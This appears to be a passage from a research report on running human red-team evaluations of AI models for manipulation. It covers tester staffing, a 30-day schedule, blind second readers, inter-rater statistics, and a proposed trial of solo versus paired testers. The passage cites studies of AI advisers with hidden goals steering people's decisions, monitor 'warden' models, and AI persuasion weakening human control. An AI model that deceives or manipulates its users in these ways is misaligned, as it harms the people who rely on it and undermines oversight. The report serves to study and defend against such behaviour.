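The caps affect staffing as much as pairing does. If testers work alone, the lab needs 12 people at three live hours a day, or 34 at one hour a day. The numbers in the table also leave almost no room for absences. Seventeen testers have a total of 408 hours, so the team falls ten hours short if one person leaves after the first week. If the lab expects to lose 10% of its live hours to illness, opt-outs and pauses, it needs 19, 24 or 38 testers.

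The test also needs second readers. At 15 messages an hour, 400 hours of testing produce 6,000 exchanges. If reading an exchange takes a minute, two independent readings of everything take 200 hours. Four readers could do this if each read for up to three hours every weekday. The three-hour limit is another assumed cap.

The readers need the files behind each conversation as well as the transcript. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), AI judges looked for manipulation by AI advisers on questions with a right answer. The judges were generally good at this when they had the source documents, but could not do it without them. Human readers might do better, but they can't notice what a summary omits if they have never seen the original.

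The 30-day schedule below starts on a Monday and uses 24 testers and four readers. It assumes that people work in pairs for a quarter of the hours, mainly for training and upsetting material.

| Period | Automated tests and briefing | Live sessions and handovers | Second reading and decision | Support contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Write the failure criteria, collect consent and opt-outs, and practise on another model | None | Name the decision-maker and train the readers | First wellbeing survey and a meeting with the counsellor |
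| Week 1 | Run scripts on Monday and Tuesday, then brief half the testers on the results | 100 hours, Wednesday to Friday | Start reading on Thursday | Counsellor on call |
| Week 2 | Repeat new failures with scripts, and give a short refresher on manipulation | 100 hours, with planned handovers on Friday | Score week 1 and list disagreements | A regular appointment for each tester |
| Week 3 | Give another refresher | 100 hours, with some testers on new topics | Score week 2 and retest doubtful findings | A half-hour assessment, including questions about attachment |
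| Week 4 | Repeat the main findings with scripts | 100 hours, Monday to Wednesday | Finish scoring by Friday | An appointment about the end of the test |
| Days 29 and 30 | None | None | Write a provisional decision, question the testers, then decide | Final survey, with a follow-up booked for a month later |

Live sessions end on the Wednesday of week 4 because conversations that finish on day 30 would reach the decision-maker unread. If the developer shortens the access period, the lab should remove tests from the plan and keep the reading time.

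### What eight people can cover

A small evaluator with eight people has 192 live person-hours under the same caps. To complete all 400 hours alone, each person would have to talk to the model for 50 hours, more than twice the cap. The evaluator has several ways to use the hours it has:

| Use of eight people | Hours of conversation | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight test alone | 192 | 48% |
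| All eight test, with a quarter of the conversation hours shared | About 154 | 38% |
| All eight test in pairs | 96 | 24% |
| Six test alone and two only read | 144 | 36% |

The last option is probably the best. It gives up 48 hours of conversation, but two people who have never talked to the model can read every transcript, spending about 36 hours each. If all eight people test, nobody on the team can give an independent second opinion.

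The evaluator should first keep the measures that cost almost nothing, which are written failure criteria, opt-outs and the right to stop with full pay. It should then keep the caps on live hours, followed by the independent readers. It can also keep a counsellor from outside the team, since three half-hour appointments for each person take 12 hours in total. It can drop live pairing, except for a tester's first sessions and the most disturbing material. It can also drop planned handovers within a conversation, since they use time that the team could spend on another test.

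The evaluator still has to drop or automate 256 hours of the original plan. Some tests can start from a recorded history, and scripts can cover others, though less thoroughly. The final report should list every question the team left out, because readers may otherwise assume the model passed on those questions.

A smaller sample is also more likely to miss a failure. If each conversation lasts four hours, testers can complete 36 conversations in 144 hours. A failure that appears in 10% of conversations would have about a 2% chance of not appearing in any of those 36, but a 53% chance of not appearing in the six that one tester can complete.

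### A version for two people

A two-person team could have one person test for 24 hours while the other runs the scripts and reads the transcripts blind. This would be better than having both people test and read each other's transcripts, even though that would give the team 48 live hours. The six hours of reading are easy to fit in, and the two can swap roles for the next model.

The team also needs a few arrangements with outsiders:

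- A third person, such as a board member or the client, decides what to do with the findings.
- Another small evaluator agrees to read any disputed transcript and offers the same service in return.
- A counsellor who doesn't know either tester's colleagues is available from the first day.
- The contract says that the test stops if the tester has to stop, and that the team still gets paid.

When only two people run the test, the reader will usually know how the tester feels about the model before opening a transcript. They can agree not to discuss the model until both have written their verdicts, but this is hard to keep up for a month in a shared office. For a finding that could delay a release, an outside reader is worth the extra cost.

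### Checking that people follow the plan

Six figures can show whether the protections are working, and all of them can look good for bad reasons.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions over the limit | The number falls when testers continue on personal accounts, or when software ends every session automatically | Requests for extensions, and references to unlogged conversations |
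| Share of transcripts read twice | Readers may skim, or may read only the short transcripts | Share of all exchanges read, and detection of planted failures |
| Agreement between testers and blind readers over time | Agreement is high when failures are rare, and rises if the readers drift too | Agreement on conversations where either person reported a failure |
| Findings reversed on retest | A model may fail only some of the time, or the lab may retest only its clearest findings | Number of attempts, and how the lab chose what to retest |
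| Use of opt-outs | No opt-outs may mean that nobody needs them or that nobody dares to use them | Who ends up with the declined topics |
| Anonymous wellbeing scores | Unhappy testers leave, and happily attached testers score well | Response rate, and the number of people who left |

Agreement needs the most care, because raters can often agree by chance. In the earlier example of the research assistant, the tester and Reader A agreed on 92.5% of conversations, but they would have agreed on 88% by chance because both called most conversations honest. Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is only 0.38. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists blinding and reporting agreement between raters as ways to avoid bias in human labels, and a lab that follows it should report kappa beside the raw percentage.

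Weekly changes in agreement can also be due to chance. If the tester and reader agree on 23 of 25 conversations in week 1 and 20 of 25 in week 4, the drop is only weak evidence that testers have drifted, because a difference at least that large would appear by chance about two times in five. The lab should look at which verdicts changed and whether the disagreements all favour the model.

A reversal on retest may also reflect variation in the model's behavior more than an error by the tester. If a model fails in 20% of attempts, five new attempts will produce no failures about a third of the time, even though the original finding was correct. The lab should decide beforehand how many attempts count as a fair retest.

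In a small team, the average wellbeing score can also rise because unhappy testers leave. If six of eight testers rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and two rate it at 3, the departure of those two raises the average from 6.75 to 8, although nobody feels better. Colleagues in a group that small may also guess who gave which answer. An outside provider can collect the scores under codes that the testers choose themselves, which lets it follow each person over time without giving the lab any names.

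Good results on all six would show that people are following the plan and mostly agreeing with each other. Testing whether the plan prevents wrong verdicts requires an experiment where the researchers know the right answer.

### A trial of working in pairs

No published trial seems to have compared testers who work alone with testers who work in pairs. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, comes closest, but its second party was another AI. In the study, 120 people made four decisions, such as whom to hire, after talking to an AI adviser. The adviser had a hidden goal in two of the decisions. For half of the participants, a "warden" model read the conversation and sent them private warnings.

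Participants made the decision the adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take good advice from an honest adviser. Everyone in the study had an adviser, so the 65.4% includes people who would have chosen that option anyway. The conversations lasted only 9 to 11 turns, and the participants were paid volunteers. Adding a second observer looks promising, but the study doesn't show that a human partner would do as well as the warden.

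A trial for testers could use a task that resembles their work. The researchers invent a bookkeeping agent and give each participant several hundred of its logs, too many to read in the time available. A model helps participants search the logs, but it is instructed to defend the false claim that the agent never changed an invoice after approval. Participants must decide whether the claim is true. The agent and invoices are fictional, so a wrong answer has no consequences outside the trial.

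The researchers randomly assign some participants to work alone and others to work in pairs, balancing the groups within each lab. Everyone judges several claims over a few days. For half of the claims, the model honestly defends something true, so participants can't score well by rejecting everything it writes. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a similar mixture in a quiz, where the persuader got a random, hidden instruction on each question to steer people towards the right or wrong answer.

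Levy and colleagues suggest another useful condition, in which a manipulative model argues for the correct answer with bad reasons. A tester who accepts those reasons would reach the right verdict without judging independently. The trial should also separately record whether participants noticed manipulation and whether their verdict was right, as *AI Watchdog* did, because people can notice pressure and still give way to it.

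### How many testers the trial needs

Suppose 30% of people working alone reach a wrong verdict on a false claim, and pairing cuts this to 15%. Both figures are assumptions. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15 and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each group needs about 121 verdicts. Each pair gives one joint verdict, so the trial needs 121 people working alone and 242 working in pairs, or 363 in total.

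That is more than ten times the largest team in the 30-day plan. A lab with 34 testers could form 12 single-tester units and 11 pairs, but a trial of that size would have at best about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the difference. If pairing reduced wrong verdicts only to 22.5%, the trial would need about 540 units per group.

Labs would therefore have to pool their testers. An invented task makes this easier, since no company has to show its unreleased model to a competitor. Repeated judgements also reduce the number of testers needed. If every unit judges two false claims, and the errors on them have a correlation of 0.3, the trial needs 79 units per group, or 237 people. A rating scale could reduce the number further. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, warnings during the conversation cut the average shift in belief from 15.3 points to 3.3, a difference of half a standard deviation.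 Detecting an effect of that size takes about 64 units per group, but a smaller shift in belief doesn't always produce a different verdict.

Pairs use twice as many people, so beating one person working alone is a low standard. The researchers can also pair the verdicts of people who worked alone, and count a claim as doubtful if either person rejected it. If their errors were independent, both would accept a false claim 9% of the time. A live pair that accepted 15% of false claims would do better than one tester but worse than two who worked separately. The researchers should also compare how often each arrangement rejects a true claim.

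The 30% is the least certain number. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a scheming AI would raise the chance that a person makes a decision that weakens human control of AI, such as merging unsafe code. The average estimates were around 20 to 30 percentage points, but the researchers' estimates for merging unsafe code ranged from under 5 to over 30. A small pilot would give a better starting figure and might show that the trial needs to be larger.

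### Consent and debriefing

Participants should know beforehand that the model may mislead them on some claims, but not which ones. This warning could weaken the manipulation, but professional testers already expect to be misled. Because their employers would be taking part, participants also need a real chance to refuse. A university could run the trial and hold the individual results itself, so that no manager learns which testers the model fooled.

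At the end, the researchers should point out every false claim to participants, show them the model's instructions and let them withdraw their data. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, which ended with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood. In a trial of testers, the researchers should also contact them a month later, since someone may remember the claim and forget the correction.

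Levy and colleagues left experiments with people to future work, partly because staff at leading AI companies are hard to recruit. They also point out that studying gradual persuasion over a long period is practically and ethically difficult. A trial of a few days avoids some of these problems, but it can't show what happens after a month with one model.

### Replacing the tester with a weaker model

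A cheaper approach is to let a strong model try to persuade a weaker one that stands in for the tester. The designated-staff plan suggests training the strong model to steer these conversations, then checking which protections stop it. Researchers could run thousands of conversations and compare, for example, a limit of 20 messages with a limit of 200. They could also find flaws in the procedure, such as a paraphrasing filter that lets threats through, before anyone talks to the model.

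The results would be weak evidence of how often people give in. When Wachowiak and colleagues repeated their four decisions with AI models in place of people, any single model predicted human choices badly because its decisions varied too little from run to run. Averaging several models brought the results closer to those from people, but many differences remained. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggests that tests between models may overestimate how easily people are persuaded in one scenario, where a model tries to obtain money.

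The stand-in can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two kinds of participant interact differently. A strong model trained against one weak model may also find odd strings of text that work only on that model. The plan's author put the chance of this at 65%.

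Pairing evaluators is especially hard to simulate. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so an experiment with them would probably understate what a second person adds. Using two different models would reduce this problem, but neither would get tired after an hour, worry about contradicting a senior colleague, or miss the tested model after the month ended.
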